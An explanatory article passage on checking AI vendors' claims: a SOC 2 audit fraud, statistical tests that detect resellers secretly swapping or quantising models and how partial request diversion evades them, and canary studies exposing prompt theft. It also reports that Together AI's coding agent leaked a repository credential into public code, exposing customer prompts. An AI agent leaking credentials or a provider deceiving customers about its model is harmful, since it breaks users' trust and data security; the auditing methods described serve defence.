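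Delve's clients had less excuse. They wanted to close sales, and the report helped them do it. DeepDelver's company negotiated the price down from $15,000 to $6,000, with a second certificate and a 200-hour security test included. It adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because rewriting them would have taken too long. When Delve's software gave the company's customers false answers based on those policies, the company said nothing.

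Some customers caught the problem without having to detect a forged audit. They asked DeepDelver's company for documents that a real audit would have left behind, namely the results of the security test and the latest risk assessment. The company had never had the test done, and its risk assessment was Delve's standard text. It lost several sales while it tried to do the missing work.

Accountants had seen signs of trouble before the article appeared. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026) that reports from some high-volume providers were the same template with a different logo. He did not name Delve. Companies that sell compliance software replied that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible.

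The AICPA responded through peer review, in which accountants inspect other firms' work. In its May 2026 guidance, described in the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, it warned reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. When they see signs of higher risk, they may compare several reports, often about five. A firm's work breaches professional standards if its reports and tests are identical because it did not adapt them to each client's risks. AICPA staff planned to begin contacting the leaders of upcoming reviews early, from 1 June, to help them choose files to examine.

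Comparing five reports should easily expose a firm that copies all of them. But the comparison won't cover firms outside the peer review programme, and Pawlicki says some of the people signing fraudulent reports may not be licensed accountants.

### Can a certificate be a bad sign?

Adverse selection occurs when one side of a market knows more about its own quality than the other side does, and an offer attracts the worst participants. For example, when everyone is charged the same price for health insurance, people who expect to be ill have the most reason to buy it. Certificates can have the same problem, because untrustworthy sellers have more to gain from looking trustworthy.

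In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman compared websites carrying a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier, with other sites. He judged them by ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites, downloaded their programs and signed up with disposable email addresses to see how much spam arrived. About 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a rival certifier, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

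Whether a seal should raise a buyer's trust depends on which sellers apply and which are approved. Suppose 10% of honest sellers apply for a seal and 25% of dishonest ones do. If the certifier approves everybody, a dishonest seller is two and a half times as likely to have the seal, so seeing it should lower a buyer's trust. If the certifier approves all the honest applicants, it must reject more than 60% of the dishonest ones before the seal should raise trust. Even if it rejected half of them, 12.5% of dishonest sellers would have the seal, compared with 10% of honest ones.

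TRUSTe was not strict enough, at least in the years Edelman studied. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had also skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised to carry out between 2006 and 2013. The company paid $200,000 to settle.

Edelman's result does not apply directly to SOC 2. Website owners could choose whether to have a seal, while many software vendors need a SOC 2 report to sell to large companies. If good and bad vendors both need a report, a buyer learns little from the fact that a vendor has one. SOC 2 examiners also need a licence, which they can lose, and they write a detailed report that readers can question. And SiteAdvisor measured spam and unwanted software, which were not quite what TRUSTe's seal certified.

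The selection may instead happen when a vendor chooses its auditor. A company with poor security has a strong reason to prefer the fastest and cheapest audit, and companies usually pick and pay their own auditors. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully when the companies they audited no longer picked and paid them. A customer should therefore give more weight to who signed a SOC 2 report than to whether a vendor has one.

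ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 are newer, and fewer customers insist on them, so vendors have more choice about whether to apply. Early applicants could be unusually careful, or they could have an unusual need to reassure buyers. AIUC-1's repeated tests should deter some vendors with weak products, if vendors can fail them.

### The case for certificates

Many of the controls in a SOC 2 report exist because companies failed without them. McKenzie cites Morgan Stanley, which paid more than $160 million in fines and settlements after a contractor sold hard drives that still held the personal data of 15 million customers. He admits that parts of compliance are theatre, and recalls training himself on health privacy rules, alone in a room, and then signing a form to confirm it. But to comply with the same rules, he encrypted a server's disk and stopped his software from copying patients' data into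 its logs. A vendor that prepares honestly for an examination is likely to find and fix some problems before the auditor arrives.

Certificates also let many customers rely on one examination. If a proper examination takes 200 hours and each of a vendor's 500 customers did its own, they would spend 100,000 hours in total, and the vendor would have to receive 500 inspection teams. A small insurer has neither the staff to do this nor the bargaining power to make a vendor allow it. Pawlicki says most vendors hire credible firms and most accounting firms use technology properly. The AICPA has an obvious interest in saying so, but one company's alleged fraud doesn't show that the average report is worthless.

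Even a small insurer can check that the report covers the product it bought, note the exceptions and excluded suppliers, look up the accounting firm's licence, and ask for one or two of the underlying documents. An insurer with 30 software vendors may also have several reports signed by the same firm. If so, it can search them for identical findings, much as DeepDelver did.

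## Can a customer tell which model is answering?

An auditor who checks the claims vendor's laptops and deletion settings doesn't normally check which model writes the summaries. The vendor may have promised GPT-6 Astra, but the insurer can judge only from the answers it receives.

A customer could ask the assistant which model it is, but this works badly. Cai and colleagues asked several models such questions, and the models usually gave only a family name and a developer. When asked for technical details such as their size, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction to claim another identity also defeated most of these checks.

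Better tests need a trusted copy of the promised model. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama, the customer can run it on its own or rented computers. If the developer keeps the model private, a customer who bought access through a reseller can use the developer's official service instead. The customer then sends the same questions to the trusted copy and the service being tested, and compares the answers.

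Even if a service runs the model it claims to, its answers won't exactly match those from a customer's own copy. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services and to their own copies of two open models, with the random choice of words switched off, and the outputs never matched exactly. Different chips and software round numbers slightly differently, and one changed word can alter everything after it. The tests therefore check whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same probabilities of giving each possible answer.

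### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) call this model equality testing. In *Model Equality Testing*, they measure how far apart two distributions are with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Call the trusted copy's distribution *P* and the service's distribution *Q*. Then

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*p*, *p′*)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q′*)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

Here *p* and *p′* are two answers from the trusted copy to the same question, *q* and *q′* are two answers from the service, E means the average, and *k* measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a simple *k* that counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or token, so "cat" and "car" score 2 when compared by character.

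Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but an answer from the copy matches an answer from the service in only 9. The MMD is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both ran the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

Chance alone can produce a small difference, so the tester can mix the two sets of answers, divide them at random and recalculate the MMD, perhaps 1,000 times. The test flags the service if the original MMD is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. This sets the false alarm rate at about 5%.

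Gao and colleagues tried the method on models they had altered themselves, asking them to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia. They measured the test's power, which is how often it detects a real change. With an average of ten answers per passage, the median power was 77.4% for quantised models, whose numbers are rounded more coarsely, and models with a hidden statistical watermark in their text. This result comes from comparing tokens, but many services return only ordinary text. When the researchers compared characters instead, the test always detected a swap from a small Llama model to a model from another family. It detected a swap to the larger Llama model of the same generation 75% of the time, and mild quantisation only 7% of the time.

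In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where customers send requests for a particular model). Nine companies ran them, and each endpoint offered one of four Llama models. The researchers accepted either of two common levels of precision as honest, and each audit cost less than $1. The test flagged 11 endpoints: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. It flagged none from Microsoft's Azure, Deepinfra, Anyscale or Together AI. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

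A service can be flagged even if the company did not secretly run another model. Heavier quantisation, a mistake in how the service picks words, or a feature that reuses old answers could each change the distribution. Perplexity's answers were unusually alike, which could come from a setting that reduces randomness. But some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Whatever the cause, Perplexity's customers were not getting that model as Meta released it.

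### The rank-based test

The Wikipedia test sends each question many times, and a dishonest provider could notice the repetition. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that sends each question to the service only once and works with ordinary questions from real chatbot users.

The tester also puts each question to the trusted copy 100 times, then scores those answers and the service's answer by how unexpected their tokens are. At each point in an answer, the trusted copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens used. If the service's answer scores higher than 73 of the 100 trusted answers, its percentile is 73.

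If the service runs the same model, every percentile is equally likely, so over 100 questions the percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. If too many fall near the top or bottom, the test flags the service.

Zhu and colleagues considered providers who divert anywhere from none to all of their requests, and averaged each test's power over that range. For a heavily quantised version of Google's Gemma 2, the rank-based test averaged 39% and the MMD test 21%. For a heavily quantised Llama, they averaged 64% and 63%. Neither test worked on mildly quantised versions of Gemma and Mistral, where the rank-based test averaged 4.9%, about its false alarm rate.

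They also found that a missing space could make an honest-looking service fail the MMD test. Hugging Face's endpoint for a Mistral model left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. Hardly any positions then matched, so the MMD test flagged the endpoint every time. When the researchers put the space back, the test flagged it 21% of the time. The rank-based test had flagged it 19% of the time even without the space.

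The rank-based test needs the trusted copy's full ranking of possible tokens, so in practice it works only for models the customer can download.

### Using a model's mistakes

A fingerprint is a pattern in a model's answers that other models rarely share. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), short for knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, builds one from obscure facts. Most models know the boiling point of water, so that question can't tell them apart. If a fact is too obscure, a model guesses differently each time. *KBF* uses facts between these extremes, on which a model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models say something else. One question asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, an industrial chemical. The test checks whether the service gives the same answer the official model gave, right or wrong.

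To build the question set, the tester asks the official model to propose obscure numerical facts, then asks it about each one several times and keeps those it answers consistently. The tester can also drop questions that a cheap model answers the same way. The tester then puts the whole set to the official model again and counts how often it contradicts its earlier answers, because an honest reseller's copy would contradict them about as often.

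For Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, the set had 224 questions, and the official model contradicted itself on about three of them (1.3%). Because three is too few to estimate the rate precisely, the method assumes that the true rate could be as high as about 4.4%. At that rate, 16 or more mismatches would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the method flags a model with at least 16. One reseller's "Sonnet 4.6" had about 30 mismatches.

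Fang and colleagues tested the method on 16 commercial models. It detected all 155 possible swaps of one of these models for a cheaper one or another in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 controls, in which the model being checked was the official one. Sixteen controls are too few to establish a very low false alarm rate, because even if the true rate were 17%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms. The researchers later ran 28 more controls with new question sets, also without a false alarm, which lowers the 17% figure to about 7%.

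Fang and colleagues then audited 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms and flagged seven, six of which were advertised as Claude models. If all 28 had served the advertised models, a 5% false alarm rate would have produced one or two flags. On seven platforms, customers could buy the same two Claude models at two prices. The test flagged the cheaper version of Claude Opus 4.6 on five of these platforms and the more expensive version on one. Resellers have more to gain by replacing expensive models, so this pattern fits deliberate substitution but doesn't prove it. Fang and colleagues recommend using the test to decide which services to investigate further.

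An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, and audits of the other models cost less. These figures exclude building the question sets, which cost $7.07 in total for six leading models. A tester can reuse a set until the official model changes. The method did not flag any of nine quantised services. That suits a customer who doesn't mind quantisation, but one who paid for full precision would need a different test.

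### The audit of unofficial resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* examined "shadow APIs", resellers that offer leading closed models without saying where they get them, often in countries where the developers don't sell them. The researchers searched the published code of academic papers for the resellers' web addresses and found 17 services used in 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of the papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

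Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested three popular services in depth, checking eight models on each for a total of 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a few fixed questions and reports which model in its library gives the most similar answers. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. On two of the services, for instance, the model advertised as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

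The exact share is open to doubt. The researchers measured a 3% false alarm rate for LLMmap on six services they had set up themselves, which would mean about one false alarm among the 24 endpoints. But LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 honest controls in a test by Fang and colleagues, a rate that would mean seven or eight. Two of the eleven endpoints also matched a larger, more expensive model from the same family as the one advertised, which a dishonest vendor would be unlikely to supply. The two services whose "GPT-5" resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should have done far worse, so it probably didn't answer those questions.

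However, all eleven also failed the MMD test on at least one set of questions, so something was different about them even if LLMmap sometimes named the wrong replacement. According to the paper, a match supports a model's identity but doesn't prove it, and a mismatch doesn't establish what the operator intended. A reseller may itself have bought from a supplier who cheated. The results apply only to the three services tested, not to the other 14 or to authorised resellers.

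The largest drop in quality came from endpoints that passed the fingerprint check. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through all three resellers, although LLMmap identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suggest that the resellers ran the real model but switched off or shortened the reasoning it does before answering. This is only a guess. The three scores were nearly identical, so the resellers may instead have shared a supplier, or some setting may have cut the answers short in the same way.

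An insurer that relied on the fingerprint alone would have concluded that nothing was wrong. Checking the model's identity therefore doesn't replace measuring how well the service does the work.

### When only some requests go elsewhere

Researchers have so far tried these tests mostly on providers that substitute every answer. A more careful cheat would send most requests to the real model and a few to a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from its quantised version. When 20% of the answers came from the quantised version, the MMD test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, no better than its false alarm rate.

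Other methods were no better at detecting quantisation, even when the provider used the quantised model for every answer. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers, programs that learn to recognise a model's style, to tell original models from quantised ones. The classifiers were right about half the time, which is no better than chance. Standard exams didn't help much either. One large Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its quantised version scored 77.8%.

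It is easier to detect diverted requests when the cheap model is very different. Suppose a provider diverts 10% of requests at random, and a test question exposes a diverted request half the time. Each question then has a 5% chance of catching the provider, and the chance that at least one of 60 questions does so is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

This assumes that the real model never gives a suspicious answer. If it does so 2% of the time, an honest provider has a 70% chance of giving at least one suspicious answer in 60, so one is no longer enough for an accusation. To keep the false alarm rate below 5%, the customer has to require at least four, which lowers the chance of catching a cheating provider from 95% to 59%. With 200 questions and a threshold of eight suspicious answers, the chance of catching one rises to about 97%.

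Fang and colleagues ran a more realistic version of this calculation by replaying stored answers from real models. After two rounds of questions, their method had a 95% chance of detecting a budget substitute if the provider diverted at least 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the models. The threshold was 22% to 55% for substitutes of similar quality to the real model. A provider that diverted 10% of requests would usually have gone undetected.

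All these figures hold only if the provider diverts test questions as often as other questions. Obscure chemistry questions would stand out in an insurer's traffic. Fang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the questions private and replacing them regularly, and show that their method still works when the questions are reworded and sent one at a time. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary questions, which are harder to spot, but did not test their method against a provider who knew how it worked.

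### How honest providers come to look guilty

The tests check whether two services behave alike, but services running the same model can behave differently for legitimate reasons. For example, the claims vendor might give the model hidden instructions to be brief and avoid legal advice, and the same model would write different summaries without them.

In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added hidden instructions to five models without replacing the models. The MMD test wrongly indicated a substitution 67% of the time, and the rank-based test did so 53% of the time.

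AgentProv checks a model by the tools it chooses rather than by how it writes. It offers the model several outside tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, asks it to schedule a meeting and records which one it picks. It repeats this 50 times in each of 20 situations, shuffling the order of the tools, and compares the choices with those of a trusted copy. Models learn in training to favor certain tools, and hidden instructions about tone or length rarely change those choices. With such instructions in place, AgentProv's false alarm rate was 7%.

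AgentProv also told apart all 630 pairs of different models in the main experiment. The MMD and rank-based tests did too, so AgentProv's advantage was in avoiding false accusations. The models in that experiment were small enough to run locally. In a further test of nine closed OpenAI models, with the official service as the trusted copy, AgentProv distinguished every pair and raised no false alarms. It only works on services that let the customer supply the tools, and an assistant that just writes summaries may not allow that.

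*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, which write and edit software, found that every method it tested, including AgentProv, wrongly flagged honest providers under some settings. A provider may be entitled to change the agent's hidden instructions, the randomness of its answers or the amount of reasoning it does. The researchers ran one model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine permitted configurations. When they switched its reasoning off, the MMD and rank-based tests flagged the provider every time. KBF flagged it in 67.5% of audits in one configuration with reasoning on.

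More testing makes this problem worse, because the two configurations do behave differently. A larger sample detects that difference more reliably, and the test still treats it as a difference between models. When Lu and colleagues compared their evidence with only the default configuration, quadrupling the evidence raised the average false alarm rate from 23.7% to 37.0%.

They first tried ignoring small differences, but some permitted settings changed the agent's behaviour more than replacing the model did. A tolerance wide enough to accept every permitted configuration also accepted all three altered versions of Qwen they tested, including a quantised one and one with its safety refusals removed.

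CertClaim instead compares the service with the genuine model in each permitted configuration, and flags the provider only if none of them matches. It combines several kinds of evidence because no single kind caught every substitute. One configuration has to match all the evidence, so a provider that substitutes another model can't attribute its tool choices to one permitted setting and its writing style to another. For Qwen3.5-27B, testing against all nine configurations cut the false alarm rate from 68.6% to 1.4%.

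The published false alarm rates for honest services vary widely, depending on who ran the test and what they changed.

| Test | Same settings as the trusted copy | Different settings |
|---|---|---|
| MMD test | 1 of 16 (Fang and colleagues); 0 of 36 (Wang and colleagues) | 29 of 30 (Fang and colleagues); 67% (Wang and colleagues); 100% with reasoning off (Lu and colleagues) |
| Rank-based test | 2 of 36 (Wang and colleagues) | 53% (Wang and colleagues); 100% with reasoning off (Lu and colleagues) |
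| KBF | 0 of 16 (Fang and colleagues) | 0 of 30 (Fang and colleagues); 67.5% in one reasoning setting (Lu and colleagues) |
| AgentProv | 0 of 36 (Wang and colleagues) | 7% (Wang and colleagues) |

Each team's method did well in that team's experiments, but KBF did much worse when a rival team chose the settings. Fang and colleagues had varied the instructions, the randomness and the background documents, but not the reasoning mode. CertClaim's good results also come from its own designers, and these papers include no tests of it by anyone else. A customer should be most sceptical of a flag when the customer doesn't know how the provider has configured the model.

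CertClaim also needs someone to write a list of permitted configurations. If the provider writes a long enough list, a cheap substitute may resemble one of the entries. The list also defines what counts as cheating. If it allows reasoning to be off, a provider could serve the real model without reasoning and pass, even if the model's medical answers were much worse. An insurer with enough bargaining power could put the list in its contract, so that the test has a clear standard and any departure from the list is a clear breach.

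### Closed models without a trusted copy

Every method so far compares the service with something the customer trusts. The insurer can compare a reseller's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's own service, but that doesn't help if it buys directly from OpenAI. If OpenAI ran a quantised version at busy times, the insurer would have no other copy of GPT-6 Astra to check it against. It could compare today's answers with last month's, but an ordinary update might explain any difference.

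More information from the provider would help customers tell which model is answering. Some services report log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token in its answer. Cai and colleagues found these much more sensitive to a change of model than the text alone, although they also vary a little between chips and software. To check them fully, the customer has to run the same model, which isn't possible with closed models. Providers can also stop reporting them. In March 2025, OpenAI gave log probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step, and Anthropic gave none.

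Ventor-QTest, another method from 2026, uses log probabilities to check a reseller of a closed model. As Fang and colleagues describe it, the tester sends the reseller the same text many times, collects only the next token each time, and compares how often each kind of token appears with the probabilities from the official service. The method has a controlled false alarm rate and doesn't need a special question set for each model. But it works only if the official service reports log probabilities, and it isn't designed to detect a reseller that sends only some requests to a different model. Fang and colleagues warn that the results of such tests depend on the provider's chips, software and quantisation as well as the model, so an honest reseller with a different setup may fail.

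The insurer bought its assistant from a software vendor, which says the assistant uses GPT-6 Astra. Most likely, the insurer can use the official model as the trusted copy, through its own OpenAI account, but doesn't know the vendor's hidden instructions. A test based on writing style would then probably report a mismatch whether or not the vendor was honest. KBF is more likely to work. It raised no false alarms when Fang and colleagues sent the questions through three widely used coding agents, each with its own built-in instructions. But they ran only four trials, and an assistant built for insurance claims may refuse to answer unrelated questions, such as those about boiling points.

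If the assistant answers and the test flags it, the insurer should repeat the test with new questions, then ask the vendor for its settings and for records from the company that ran the model. These could reveal an innocent difference in configuration or show which company in the chain switched the model. A pass would be good evidence against a crude substitution of the model for every answer, but the vendor could still be sending a tenth of the requests to another model, running a quantised version, or charging for tokens the model never produced.

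## Can a customer tell where its data goes?

In 2024, Together AI's endpoints passed Gao and colleagues' test of whether an API serves the model it claims to. That test could not show what the company did with prompts, and in November 2026 Together AI disclosed that an outsider had downloaded stored samples of prompts.

Customers can investigate what happens to their data in three ways. They can plant false secrets in prompts and wait for someone to use them. They can record what their own browsers send out. They can check whether a later model shows signs of having learned from their data.

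### One secret in one prompt

Suppose the insurer writes a doctor's report about an invented patient and includes a link to her scans. The link uses a web address that the insurer created for this report and gave to nobody else. The insurer sends the report to the claims assistant once. If a computer in another country requests that page three weeks later, a person or program has read the report or copied the link from it.

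The link is a canary, and it works because the insurer used it only once. If the insurer had put the same link in reports to three vendors, it couldn't tell which vendor's report led to a visit. With a different link in each report, the insurer can look up the visited link in its own records and find the vendor, the model, the time and the privacy setting.

That identifies the route the report took, but several companies may have handled it. To narrow down the source, the insurer can send some canaries through a router and others directly to the inference provider. If people touch only the canaries that went through the router, the leak is probably at the router or at another company the router forwards requests to. The insurer should also create some canaries that it never sends. If anyone touches one of those, the leak is in the insurer's own systems.

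*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) lists four kinds of bait that the security company Dragos used. Some are stronger evidence of wrongdoing than others.

| Bait | Sign that someone read it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unique web link | A computer requests the page | A security scanner or the model's own search tool opened it |
| Reference to a private code repository | A program tries to copy the code | A coding tool was trying to do its job |
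| Key to an empty account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service | Someone tries to log in | A program was checking whether an exposed key still worked |
| Server password | Someone tries to log in | Hardly any |

### What Dragos found

HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, published the study on 19 November 2026. Between July and November his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, putting each secret in only one prompt to one provider. Dragos controlled the servers and accounts the secrets led to, so it could see every attempt to use a secret.

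The team found signs that attackers were stealing data from three inference providers. The earliest theft dated from mid-July, and none of the three knew about the stealing until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, Dragos sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October, and the attackers took every request it sent in those periods. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the attackers tried some keys within hours, searched the accounts for more passwords, and tried to add their own users to keep their access.

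Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests where they first arrived. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* points out that a customer's retention setting could not have protected those requests if the theft happened before the provider applied the setting. In the other two breaches, the attackers took some requests that Dragos had marked for zero data retention. Secrets from two of the providers turned up together on one rented server, which suggests that a single attacker broke into both. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests as well, since the providers handled them alongside the bait.

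Other leaks required no break-in. On one online marketplace, sellers compete to run models, and each request goes to the cheapest seller. Dragos found that some sellers had turned on request logging and were collecting the prompts. One person, using a Mac on a home broadband connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. Someone using the same computer also tried several of the AWS keys. Dragos had sent one of those keys through a different router, whose operator was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The operator has since told Dragos that it stopped.

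Moore's post also describes an unnamed Chinese AI lab whose systems opened links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models between July and October. They opened links from about two-thirds of the prompts marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, so the settings gave no visible protection. Prompts sent to US companies that host the lab's models set off the same link-opening program, so a customer could have chosen an American provider and still had its data reach the lab.

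To find companies that customers hadn't been told about, the team put the address of an image on a Dragos server into each request. Any system that fetched the image revealed its own internet address. The team also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wrapped the next company's error message in its own, which exposed the chain of companies. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos could not identify.

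### How the companies responded

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers, withdrawn zero data retention status from 125 endpoints, and notified every customer who might be affected. Not all 125 endpoints had failed a test, because OpenRouter included some as a precaution. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It is adapting Dragos's method to run the checks continuously, and will require validation before an endpoint gets its status back. KBY Technologies notes that neither company has said whether the three providers OpenRouter removed are the three that Dragos found.

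OpenRouter's announcement links to notices from three providers: Novita, Phala and Together AI. Together AI's *Security event* concerns some prompts that customers sent in June and July. The company had collected these samples for software testing, with what it says was authorisation, and kept them in a private online repository. Faisal's (2026) *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* reports that one of the company's AI coding agents then put a credential for that repository into public code. The leaked credential exposed the prompts only because Together AI had kept them. An outsider used it to download the samples, which included five decoys planted by security researchers. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that the outsider then tried out secrets found in the samples.

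The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified MiniMax, a Chinese company, as the one whose cloud systems exposed users' data, including data from users who had opted out of retention. On 24 November MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, MiniMax acknowledged that some of these requests were marked for zero data retention. It switched the mechanism off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached anyone else.

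If MiniMax is the lab in Moore's post, this explains a good deal, because security software often opens links to check whether they are dangerous. It also fits a detail in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report on OpenRouter's warning to its users. Something opened the test links 40 to 130 hours after Dragos sent them, so the links must have been stored somewhere in the meantime.

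Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one of the prompts, someone posted the secret link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had told the provider only the link's first eight characters, so it concluded that whoever posted the link was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt. But someone with those eight characters could have found the full link in a log containing only links, and staff investigating Dragos's complaint would have had a reason to search for it. Dragos also found that a program on a different cloud service tried to copy private code repositories named in the prompts, which fits less well with MiniMax's explanation.

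Even under the innocent explanation, MiniMax stored parts of prompts that customers had asked it not to store. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers who had used three of those models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed.

### How far to trust the study

Dragos sells security products and services, so alarming results are good for its business. It published dates, approximate counts, the attackers' methods and the names of some of their tools, but its post left out the names of the three breached providers, the marketplace and the Chinese lab. Withholding a name can be reasonable while a company is still repairing its systems, but outsiders then can't repeat the test on the same companies. Customers of a breached provider may not learn of the breach until the provider or a router tells them.

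The companies' responses support several of the study's findings. MiniMax confirmed that it had opened links from requests marked for zero data retention, Together AI found researchers' decoys among its stolen samples, and a router admitted forwarding traffic. OpenRouter removed three paying partners after its own investigation, which it had no obvious reason to do if it thought the evidence was weak. The marketplace findings have less outside support.

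The study doesn't show how often AI services leak data in general, because Dragos chose which services to test and a few bad providers could account for most of the touched canaries.

By default, OpenRouter may send requests to providers that store data, but customers can restrict their requests to endpoints with zero data retention. Turning off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on prompts, but not those that store prompts without training on them. Dragos recommends choosing inference providers by name, avoiding reseller marketplaces, and checking that a privacy setting changes where requests go.

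### What silence means

A touched canary proves that somebody or some program had access to the prompt. An untouched one proves much less, because two things have to happen before the customer sees anything: the prompt has to leak, and whoever has it has to try the secret. The expected number of signals is

canaries sent × chance that a prompt leaks × chance that someone tries a leaked secret

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 leaks and thieves try a fifth of the secrets they steal. For a study as large as Dragos's, that gives

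2,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.2 = 40 signals

An insurer that sent 500 canaries would expect 0.01 signals, so it would have about a 1% chance of seeing any. It would need to send about 150,000 for a 95% chance. If it had thought there was a 10% chance that its vendor leaked at this rate, seeing no signal after 500 canaries should lower that estimate only to 9.9%.

Small tests are much better at detecting wholesale theft. If an attacker copies every request and tries a fifth of the secrets, 14 canaries give the insurer about a 96% chance of at least one signal. The insurer must send them during the theft, so it should spread them over the year instead of sending them all at once.

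The bait also has to be something the thief wants. People who steal prompts to find cloud passwords will try an AWS key, but someone who wants to sell medical records has no use for one. A medical record can't be used to log in, so the insurer could give its invented patient a working email address and phone number, used nowhere else, and see whether anyone contacts her. This wouldn't detect a vendor that only stored the report or an employee who only read it. A careful thief might also recognise the bait and leave it alone.

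Routers are better placed than most customers to run such a test. OpenRouter can send canaries to all its providers every day, and if one provider's canary gives a signal, it can warn everyone who used that provider. However, OpenRouter earns money from those providers, and it can't use its own canaries to show that it doesn't leak anything itself.

### What the browser sends

Canaries can take weeks to produce a signal, but a customer can find some leaks immediately by recording the traffic that leaves its own computers. Websites commonly include software from other companies, for instance to count visitors or measure advertising, and this software can send data to those companies from the user's browser.

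*Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 popular chatbot websites. The researchers, from the University of California, Davis, opened a new account on each site and typed "pregnancy test near me". They recorded everything the browser sent until the answer was complete, decoded it, and searched it for the prompt, the chat's title and web address, and the user's name and email address. They also searched for hashes of the email address, which are scrambled codes computed from it. Two companies that hold the same email address can compute the same hash and recognise the same person.

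| What the browser sent to another company | Chatbots, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Any information | 17 |
| The address or identifier of the chat | 15 |
| Readable text of the conversation, through session replay | 3 |

Session replay software records what appears on a page so that the website's owner can watch how people use it. On a chatbot's page, that includes the conversation. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the question and parts of the answer to Microsoft's session replay service, Clarity. Genspark also sent the whole prompt to Google Maps to display a map, which someone asking for a nearby shop might expect.

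Most of the sharing revealed less. A chat's address lets an advertising company link several pieces of information to the same chat, but it doesn't contain the conversation. If the user has made the chat public, though, anyone with the address may be able to read it. Some sites also put words from the prompt into the page's title, which other companies' software then collected. On Claude's website, the title went to Intercom, which supplies the customer support window. A company may have a contract with such a supplier and name it in its privacy policy, so this sharing doesn't necessarily break any promise.

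The count of 17 depends on how the researchers defined another company. They found that Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai sent nothing to third parties. Gemini did send the page title to Google Analytics, but the researchers counted this as internal because Google owns both. That would do little to reassure someone who wants to keep a health question away from advertising companies. Microsoft's Copilot also uses Clarity, but it sends the data to a Microsoft address, and the researchers found no readable conversation in it.

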